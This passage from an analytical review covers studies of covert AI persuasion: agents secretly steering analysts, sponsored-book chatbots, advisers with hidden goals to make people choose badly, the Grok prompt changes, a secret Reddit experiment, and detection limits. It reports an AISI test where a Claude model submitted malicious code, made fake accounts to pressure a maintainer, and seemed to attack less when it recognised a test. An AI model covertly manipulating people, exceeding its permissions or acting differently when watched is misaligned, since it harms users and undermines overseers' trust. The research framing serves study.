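In those experiments the AI's only task was to persuade. An agent that does someone's work can also influence that person through the suggestions it makes along the way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

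In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much the cooperative's subsidised advisory service for members raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it.

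*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options for four choices in the analysis that had no single right answer. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare changes in productivity between farms that joined and farms that did not. They could assess the service for the whole membership or only for enrolled farms, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

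For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent was given that option in a hidden instruction. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the instruction also included directions to stay honest, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against the assigned option.

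Across the four analytical choices, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An analyst whose agent favoured an option was 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than one whose agent favoured the alternative. The agent usually spoke first, so many analysts had probably not yet formed a view. But even among those who had taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, and Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that its disagreement made switching 53 points more likely than its agreement did.

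Nobody guessed that the agent's position had been fixed in advance. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A little over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% is not a detection rate, because an analyst who explains why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give her reason and may see no need to say who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions correctly. Some may have known that they were following the agent and not minded, because it seemed competent and the choice seemed minor. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not separate analysts who were convinced from those who merely went along. The difference hardly matters to anyone relying on the finished report,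 because in both cases they would take the signature to mean that the analyst had made an independent judgement, when she had not.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted that choice by 17 points (*p* = 0.069, above the usual 5% threshold). In a sample of 50 people, this result is compatible with a substantial effect or with none. The lean on the recommendation also did not reliably push analysts into advising against their own estimates (an estimated effect of 23 points, *p* = 0.110).

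But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier choices. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. A service that raises both yields and spending might meet that target if the analyst measures yield per hectare but miss it if she measures yield per unit of cost. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations knowing only which side the coin had given the agent on each of the four earlier choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's advice on the final question and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

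That last analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it beforehand, and it rests on only 50 recommendations. They also registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Registering late weakens the safeguard against choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. A flexible choice of analysis seems unlikely to produce a 72-point effect from nothing, but the results near the threshold deserve more caution.

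An operator may not need to assign the agent a lean. KIberblick reports that in a check with no assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Thousands of analysts using the same agent could therefore make the same debatable choices, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Ordinary review would not catch this, because a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none.

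People also have a good reason to follow such an agent. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who has just watched an agent write correct code might reasonably trust its advice on which measure to use. But that choice takes a different skill, and it can't be tested the way code can, because nothing in the data settles whether a cooperative should care more about land or about money.

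It is less clear than the headline figure suggests that the agent manipulated anyone. It gave honest arguments that the analysts could inspect and reject, as in ordinary persuasion. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be covert and must target a weakness. The agent's lean was certainly covert, but it was not instructed to look for weaknesses, though a busy expert's willingness to accept the first sensible proposal may count as one. Klenk asks whether the influencer cares if its method reveals the person's reasons. Telling the agent to yield to clear evidence showed some care about this, but choosing its side by coin toss showed none. Tarsney's account concerns whether influence moves people away from their own considered view. Where the analysts would have had such a view, the random choice of side should have led the agent to push them away from it about half the time.

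The analysts were misled only about whether the recommendation was evidence, not about farming. A competent adviser's recommendation is normally some evidence that the option is better. Here it was not, because a coin toss had decided which option to recommend, and the opposite result would have produced an equally confident case for the alternative. The analysts could not have discovered this even by checking every argument. The lean was therefore covert manipulation in the sense of influence with a hidden aim, though it was a mild kind, and an analyst could have countered it by asking for the best case for the other option. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

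### Shoppers and sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied hidden influence used to sell products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, picking them at random. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest on average, and a shopper who ignored all promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

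About 400 people shopped under each of five conditions. In the first, they used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and 22.4% chose one, barely more than chance. In the second, they told a chatbot what they wanted, and it also showed sponsored books first but described every book in neutral language. This time 26.8% chose a sponsored book, not reliably more than with the search page, so conversation on its own did not make the shop much more persuasive.

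The chatbot became far more persuasive when the researchers told it to steer people towards the sponsored books, and 61.2% of shoppers chose one. The result was similar for all five language models in the experiment, which came from different companies.

Another group used the same persuasive chatbot but was warned that it would promote some products, each of which had a "Sponsored" label beside it. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade subtly and hide that it was doing so. Fewer people in this group chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but that was still about 14 percentage points more than with the neutral chatbot.

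After shopping, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 2.9% for the search page and 3.6% for the neutral chatbot. It was 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot, 35.1% when shoppers using that chatbot also had the warning and labels, and 9.5% for the chatbot that concealed its intent.

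These scores are low mostly because most people noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any, but they were usually right about which books it had favoured. With the concealed version, 14.6% reported bias. The published scores imply that roughly 10% did so even with the neutral chatbot, so the concealed version made only about five more people in a hundred suspicious, while it moved about 14 more in a hundred to a sponsored book.

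Hiding the intent, however, removed about three-fifths of the effect. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive version gained 34 points and the concealed version 14. This directly supports the sceptics' claim that an operator must choose between persuasive strength and secrecy. But the concealed version still had a large effect, and more than three-quarters of the people who used the version that made no effort to hide its persuasion did not notice it.

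How the chatbot steered people helps to explain why so few noticed. It praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, but praise did not predict who would buy. The best predictors were reservations about the other books and brief, flat descriptions of them. A shopper who reads an enthusiastic paragraph can discount it as a sales pitch, whereas she has little reason to question one dull sentence about a book she might have loved. The persuasive chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and the concealed version about 29 more. (The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so people who were already easy to persuade may have prompted more of them.)

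Salvi and colleagues correctly conclude that the label did not significantly reduce persuasion, but it may still have had some effect. The share of shoppers choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the label, and given the margins of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points or there could be none. The comparison is slightly weaker than one between groups recruited together, because the researchers ran the labelled condition in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January. The result rules out fairly well that a warning and a label would bring the share back down to the 27% seen with a neutral chatbot.

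Participants could then keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead. Those the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. The conviction cannot have been very deep, since in every condition more than 60% took the dollar over a book that cost at least $2.99. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasive conditions, or perhaps one in seven of those who had first kept it.

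### Advice designed to be worse

In both the shopping study and the trial with analysts, the hidden aim was to steer people towards options that were roughly as good as the alternatives. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues instead gave an AI adviser the goal of making people choose badly.

Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some considered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes), and others considered emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend or criticism at work. Each situation came with four options, one of them clearly the best for the person described. The bad purchases included a cheap product that probably did not exist and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. The bad responses were withdrawing, venting without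 reflection, and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser. The second group's adviser had hidden instructions that gave it 100 points if the person ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and nothing for the best one. The third group's adviser had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics, including charm, guilt and false urgency. All the advisers had a rough profile of the participant's personality.

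In the emotional situations, people shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral adviser and 42.3% with the adviser that had a hidden goal. For purchases, the figure with the hidden-goal adviser was about 61%. The paper puts the neutral adviser's figure for purchases at 35.8% in its abstract but 28.3% in its results, so the hidden goal added between 26 and 33 percentage points. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the later version in the journal *PNAS*, which reports a shift of up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The effect is large in every version, but its exact size is uncertain.

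Adding the psychological tactics did not make the adviser reliably more effective, but it did seem to make participants more suspicious of it. Some participants mentioned hidden motives in their comments, although the researchers had not asked about them. Among those choosing purchases, 5 of 38 (13.2%) did so when the adviser had only the hidden goal, and 11 of 38 (28.9%) did so when it also had the tactics. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck. If it is real, an operator would do better to leave the tactics out.

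Most participants still liked the advisers with hidden goals. For purchases, 86.8% called theirs helpful, against 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A company that judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction would barely notice if it was working against customers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at manipulating people or more likely to refuse.

### Strength against detection

The table lists these results. The experiments measured different things, so the useful comparisons are between conditions of the same experiment.

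| Experiment | Condition | How far people moved | How many noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy arguments | AI argues openly | About 13 points out of 100, against the control group | Nothing hidden to notice, except that the partner was an AI |
| Choosing a book (20% by chance) | Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% chose a sponsored book | 2.9% average detection score |
| | Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
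| | Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| | Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| | Persuasive chatbot that conceals its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Hypothetical purchases (28.3% or 35.8% with a neutral adviser) | Hidden goal | About 61% of cases shifted to a harmful option | 13.2% mentioned a hidden motive unprompted |
| | Hidden goal with tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems (12.8% with a neutral adviser) | Hidden goal | 42.3% | 8.1% |
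| | Hidden goal with tactics | 41.5% | 9.7% |
| Data analysis (50% by chance) | Hidden lean | Analysts followed it on 86% of choices | Nobody suspected an assigned position |

The book experiment supports the trade-off between strength of influence and secrecy. The advice experiment suggests that clumsy tactics can raise suspicion without increasing influence. The result with the analysts is difficult for sceptics to explain, because the agent's influence was very strong and no one suspected its assigned position.

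A likely explanation is that the analysts were choosing between options that competent people could defend equally well. A small push can settle such a choice, and the person has no reason to question it afterwards. The same is true of shoppers choosing between unfamiliar novels. People with settled political opinions are harder to sway, which may partly explain why the hidden instruction about basic income moved people so little in the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues. If this explanation is right, hidden influence is most dangerous in the decisions that people are happiest to delegate.

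None of the effects was universal. Even with the most persuasive chatbot, almost two in five shoppers chose an unsponsored book. The 86% figure for analysts is higher, but it is a share of choices rather than people, and the analysts had little reason to resist on those matters.

### Where the laboratory stops

Simon objects that researchers pay people for their attention. This objection applies most clearly to the policy debates, and less to the shopping chatbot and the programming agent, which resemble tools people already choose to use.

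The stakes were also low. Participants in the advice experiment would not actually get the fitness tracker or lose the friend, and the farming cooperative was fictional. People might check advice more carefully when choosing a pension or a cancer treatment, but they might also rely more on an adviser when they are frightened or don't understand the choice, so real stakes would not necessarily shrink the effect. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions for good ethical reasons, but a manipulative adviser might harm those people most.

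Participants also had little chance to resist with help from others. Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers not to look up the books elsewhere. The shoppers saw no advertisements from rival shops for better books and heard no criticism of the sponsored novel from friends.

Participants may also have been unusually trusting, because people who join a university study reasonably expect the researchers not to harm them. They had only one session in which to notice the system's influence. An analyst who worked with the same agent every day might eventually notice that it always recommends yield per hectare, or she might come to accept that measure as the normal way to do the job.

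## Hidden influence in everyday use

Outside a laboratory, people can choose whether to discuss basic income with a chatbot, and they can switch to another chatbot if they find one tiresome. To test how a hidden bias would fare under those conditions, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service and got thousands of American voters to use it for about three months.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

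In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The service worked much like ChatGPT. It could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, and it ran on two existing language models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences.

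For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instructions about basic income. The researchers paid people to plan trips with it, check political claims and look up economic data, so that they would be used to it before it began to take sides. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against whatever they already thought about basic income. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. For eight weeks, the researchers paid each user $4 for every week in which the user held at least ten conversations on any subject.

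Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the hidden instruction a good chance of working. American politicians seldom discuss it, so few voters have firm views on it. It is also relevant to jobs, money and automation, which people already raise with chatbots. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

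Under the heading "Private confidential goals", the instruction told the model to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as taxes, poverty or work, to explain what a basic income is, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. If no opening came up, the model was to say nothing about the policy. The researchers tuned the wording by replaying the opening messages of real conversations and counting how often the chatbot raised the policy. With their first draft, it did so in 8 of 40 test conversations when it was in favour and 2 of 40 when it was against. Tuning narrowed this gap, but over the eight weeks, users whose chatbot favoured the policy still had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot opposed it. The arguments against the policy also tended to start by granting its benefits.

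The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-instruction group to come across the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and some suggested questions about money to the service for all three groups, and by the end 60% of the hidden-instruction group had come across the topic at least once. Without these additions, reaching the same share would have taken about eleven more weeks. About 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations mentioned basic income.

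After the eight weeks, the hidden instruction had moved attitudes by 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be twice as large or almost nothing. Votes in a hypothetical ballot shifted the same way by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

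### Why so little got through

An average over the whole group understates what the argument did to the people who heard it. To correct for this, Velez and colleagues worked out how much the hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once. The answer was 51 percentage points, which is lower than 60 because some of the mentions took no clear side. If the instruction did nothing to users who never heard the argument, the whole effect must have come from those 51 people in every 100, so the effect on each of them was on average

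0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

If rarity were the only problem, this figure would be close to 0.36. It is about a fifth of that, so even the people who heard the argument were not moved much.

Velez and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence against rarity as the explanation. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings there would be for the instruction. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, if every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the expected difference between those two groups would be only about 0.03 SD, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

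A likelier explanation is that the remarks were short. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users who encountered the argument did so in two or three conversations, for a total of roughly 150 words in eight weeks. The remarks also came during other tasks, when people had little reason to argue back and the chatbot had little chance to answer their doubts.

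Some of the tenfold gap may be due to forgetting. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, while a remark about basic income might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the corrected hidden effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. Those people were not randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive. Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted a month, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey when the hidden effect turned out to be so small.

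A trial run in July is the best evidence that a chatbot's hidden slant can have more effect when the user brings up the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever anyone mentioned it. For the other half, it had instructions to present both sides. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the remarks about basic income on the same service. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and after nine weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

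In the rehearsal, the chatbot could slant a whole answer the user had asked for, as the programming agent did with the analysts in Anthropic's trial. An operator who wants hidden influence would do better to wait for people to ask about a subject than to slip that subject into help with their budgets. But few people ask. In an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and roughly one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

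### What the users noticed

Even the restrained version made users think somewhat less of the service. People in the hidden-instruction group were more inclined than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These shifts are small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. Trust in the service did not measurably fall, and neither did the number of messages people sent.

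The steady use is weak evidence that users didn't mind, because the researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week. Some might have left for a rival if doing so hadn't meant losing $4. The ratings also don't show what bothered people. Some may have suspected a political purpose, while others may have found it odd that a question about rent ended with a remark about government policy.

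The open conversation raised people's feeling of being persuaded by 1.55 SD, about twelve times as much as the hidden instruction did, and changed their attitudes about ten times as much. Concealment therefore reduced suspicion and influence in nearly the same proportion. The comparison is rough, since one rating covers weeks of ordinary use and the other a single chat, but it fits the sceptics' claim that an operator cannot gain much more influence without raising more suspicion.

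A real company's chatbot might have a larger effect than the one Velez and colleagues tested, because several features of the experiment probably limited its effect. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources. Four weeks is a short time to build trust. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. However, the researchers expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, and few companies would pay their customers to keep talking.

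A real operator would also have no reason to argue against everyone's view. Opponents of basic income moved more than supporters (0.057 SD versus 0.022 SD), and a company that favoured basic income would need to persuade only the opponents. The difference may be due to chance or to the greater number of remarks in favour, but it suggests the average shift understates what an operator with one fixed aim could achieve.

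So the experiment is good evidence that occasional asides change little, but much weaker evidence about a model that slants every answer the same way for years, whatever the subject.

### Grok in February and May 2025

Only the user sees a strange remark in a private chat, but Grok answers many questions in public replies on the social network X, which helps explain why its insertions about South Africa came to light so quickly. According to a statement by its developer, xAI, in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the behaviour the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*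 (2025). The insertions lasted a few hours.

*Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes a user who asked Grok how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then abruptly added a paragraph about the supposed genocide. The paragraph would have been poor propaganda even if the user had asked about that subject, because it ended with Grok saying it was sceptical of both sides. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed anyone's mind.

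An earlier change to Grok was much less conspicuous. Grok had been naming Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. In February 2025, an instruction was added to stop this. Users spotted it, and xAI acknowledged the change, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and removed the instruction. The Decoder reports that in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the instructions had not changed again. The Decoder suspects that xAI was steering the model by some other means, such as further training, but an ordinary update could have had the same result.

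Users who asked Grok about misinformation in April received a cautious answer that left out two names, and they could have noticed the omission only if they had seen the older answers. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the May episode, but publishing them would not reveal a bias produced by training.

### Four months on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment by hand before posting it, according to Retraction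 Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). To tailor the replies, they also used a second AI to guess people's age, race, gender, location and politics from their past posts.

No user, moderator or journalist exposed the experiment while it was running. The researchers disclosed it by emailing the moderators, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, and the moderators told the forum in late April. Reddit said it did not know about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

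Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* mentions that Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people without telling the owner. But removing an account as spam does not reveal that it was part of a campaign, or warn the people who have already read its comments. It is also unclear how many readers privately suspected that a machine had written the comments. Because everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym, they had no way to check whether a commenter who claimed to be a Black man was human.

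Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. The AI accounts collected 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts this at the 98th percentile of the forum's real users. However, giving a delta takes little effort, nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted, and the people giving deltas had asked to hear the other side.

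The accounts hid who was speaking, but everyone on r/changemyview knows that a reply is meant to persuade. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can pass as a series of people for months in a place where persuasion is welcome. It doesn't show whether an AI could hide a persuasive purpose for as long. Linch considers the lies the most informative part, because a real manipulator would also lie and most laboratory studies forbid lying. Few researchers are likely to repeat the work, because the university gave the lead investigator a formal warning and Reddit threatened legal action.

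### Influence that nobody planned

In the cases so far, somebody decided to steer people. To look for harmful influence that nobody planned, Anthropic studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One of its own models rated each conversation for its potential to give the user less accurate beliefs or value judgements that were not really theirs, or to lead them to act against their own values. The company calls these outcomes "disempowerment". Researchers checked the ratings against human labels.

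A severe risk to the accuracy of someone's beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, or about 1,150 conversations in a sample of this size. The rate was one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were far more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each type. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In typical severe cases, a user proposed a speculative theory and Claude confirmed it with replies such as "EXACTLY", or a user asked for a message to a partner and sent Claude's draft unchanged.

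Anthropic does not think that Claude was manipulating these users. They asked what to do, accepted the answer with little resistance, and in the company's view gave up their own judgement voluntarily. That is fair with regard to intent, but someone who hears that her theory is right may not realise that the model tends to agree with people, in which case she will take its agreement as independent confirmation. Carroll and colleagues warned that training on human approval could lead to this sort of unintended influence.

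Users' ratings of these conversations matter more for the argument about detection. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or value judgements, and some wrote that they immediately regretted it. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to approve. The most misled users were therefore among the least likely to complain, which weakens any safeguard that relies on user reports.

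The study has limits. Anthropic was examining its own product, and it could mostly see only that a conversation looked risky, not what happened to the person afterwards. The share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users had rated, and the company cannot say whether Claude, its users or their rating habits had changed.

### Fake accounts and their audiences

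Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on propagandists who used ChatGPT, many of them working from Russia, China or Iran. The first covered five operations. According to the summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

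These operations failed at the first step, attracting readers, but others may succeed. OpenAI can describe only the customers it catches, and a careful operator can run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no company sees the output. The first report is also more than two years old.

Attention is less of an obstacle when the target is one person who has to read the messages. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran in July on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

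When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising a test. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

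The incident is evidence that a current model will sometimes try covert social pressure on a stranger. It doesn't show that the pressure works. But software maintainers routinely rely on the opinions of people they have never met when deciding whose code to accept, so a few invented colleagues may influence a maintainer more than hundreds of invented voters influence someone on a social network.

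### Missing, or only unseen?

Tadepalli looked for evidence of AI persuasion in the real world and found very little. Such evidence should be visible by now if AI can out-argue champion debaters and every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans paid for about 90% of this and lost badly. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

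That is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and polls go wrong for many reasons. Advertisements made with AI also bear little resemblance to the conversations that worked so well in experiments.

Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that canvassed by text message are more informative. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For a million voters, that is 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Even if every long conversation shifted votes by the 21 points that Velez and colleagues measured for their open one, a generous assumption for a choice between candidates, the campaign would gain only about 360 to 710 votes. Tadepalli gives much the same explanation as Simon, that people in experiments have already agreed to listen. Linch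 also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the laboratory results, and rates AI's skill at persuasion, broadly defined, between that of an average person and an average professional.

Both arguments mostly concern persuasion that people can see. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends. Hidden influence that succeeded would also be missing from the record. Of the deliberate attempts described here, outsiders discovered only the two changes to Grok's instructions. The Zurich researchers disclosed what they had done, Velez and colleagues published their own experiment, and OpenAI found the propagandists by examining accounts that nobody else could see.

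How much the silence proves depends on how likely a campaign would have been to come to light. Suppose that, before looking, someone puts the probability that a certain kind of covert campaign has taken place at *p*, and that such a campaign would have been exposed by now with probability *d*. If no campaign has been exposed, the probability that one took place falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

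Let *p* be 20%. For clumsy campaigns, with a 90% chance of exposure, the silence lowers the probability to about 2%. For careful ones, with a 10% chance of exposure, it lowers the probability only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but in general the silence is a good reason to doubt that there have been many clumsy successes and little reason to change one's mind about careful ones.

Large, widespread effects on issues that pollsters follow are unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a chatbot had persuaded a tenth of the country to support a basic income, pollsters would have seen the change even if they could not explain it. But a shift of one percentage point, like the one Velez and colleagues estimated for their hidden instruction, could not be distinguished from a polling error of four percentage points.

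## How people and software detect influence

Detecting a covert campaign depends partly on what people look for. They might look for signs that a machine wrote a message, that the message uses a manipulative tactic, that several accounts are acting together, or that somebody's views have changed. Finding one of these reveals little about the others. For example, everyone who used the budget chatbot knew that a machine was writing, but they couldn't infer its purpose from that.

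### Recognising machine writing

Most people do little better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of how well people recognise AI-generated content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers could not say with confidence that people beat chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers gave almost identical ratings to news written by people and by six language models, some small enough to run on a home computer. After about 30 items, the readers became less accurate and increasingly called everything fake.

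Conversation doesn't necessarily help people recognize an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of research on AI risks, cites a study in which people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes and took it for a human 77% of the time.

Confidence is also a poor sign of accuracy. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3% of human posts but only 43.0% of posts that an AI had altered. They called 10.6% of the altered posts "definitely human" and 5.1% of the human posts "definitely AI". Because participants could also answer "don't know", the 43.0% does not mean they did worse than chance. They suspected AI in only about 22% of the human posts, so they had picked up some real signs of it, but they assumed a human author when in doubt.

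The evidence on whether people can learn to detect AI-written text is mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which training raised accuracy to only about 55% on text from GPT-3, a model released in 2020. It also cites evidence that people who write with language models every day identify AI-written non-fiction very accurately and can point to the phrases that gave it away. Long practice may therefore be more effective than a short lesson.

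Software can try to detect AI-written text by looking for unusually predictable words or for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the AI's developer adds to its output. Rewriting the text can weaken both signs, and someone who runs a downloadable model can leave the watermark out. The bigger limitation is that even a perfect detector of machine text would flag the many honest people who now use AI to polish their writing, and would miss a human propagandist.

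### Noticing an attempt to persuade

People seem to be even worse at noticing manipulation during a conversation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, asked 150 people to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it praised one hotel warmly but gave only one flat sentence to a cheaper, better-reviewed hotel nearby.

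Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Even in the groups that had read definitions of the tactics beforehand, the typical participant flagged nothing. People flagged 4% of the messages that flattered them and 14% of those in which the chatbot claimed human memories or sensations. Some may have noticed more than they reported, because they were busy with a task and flagging took effort.

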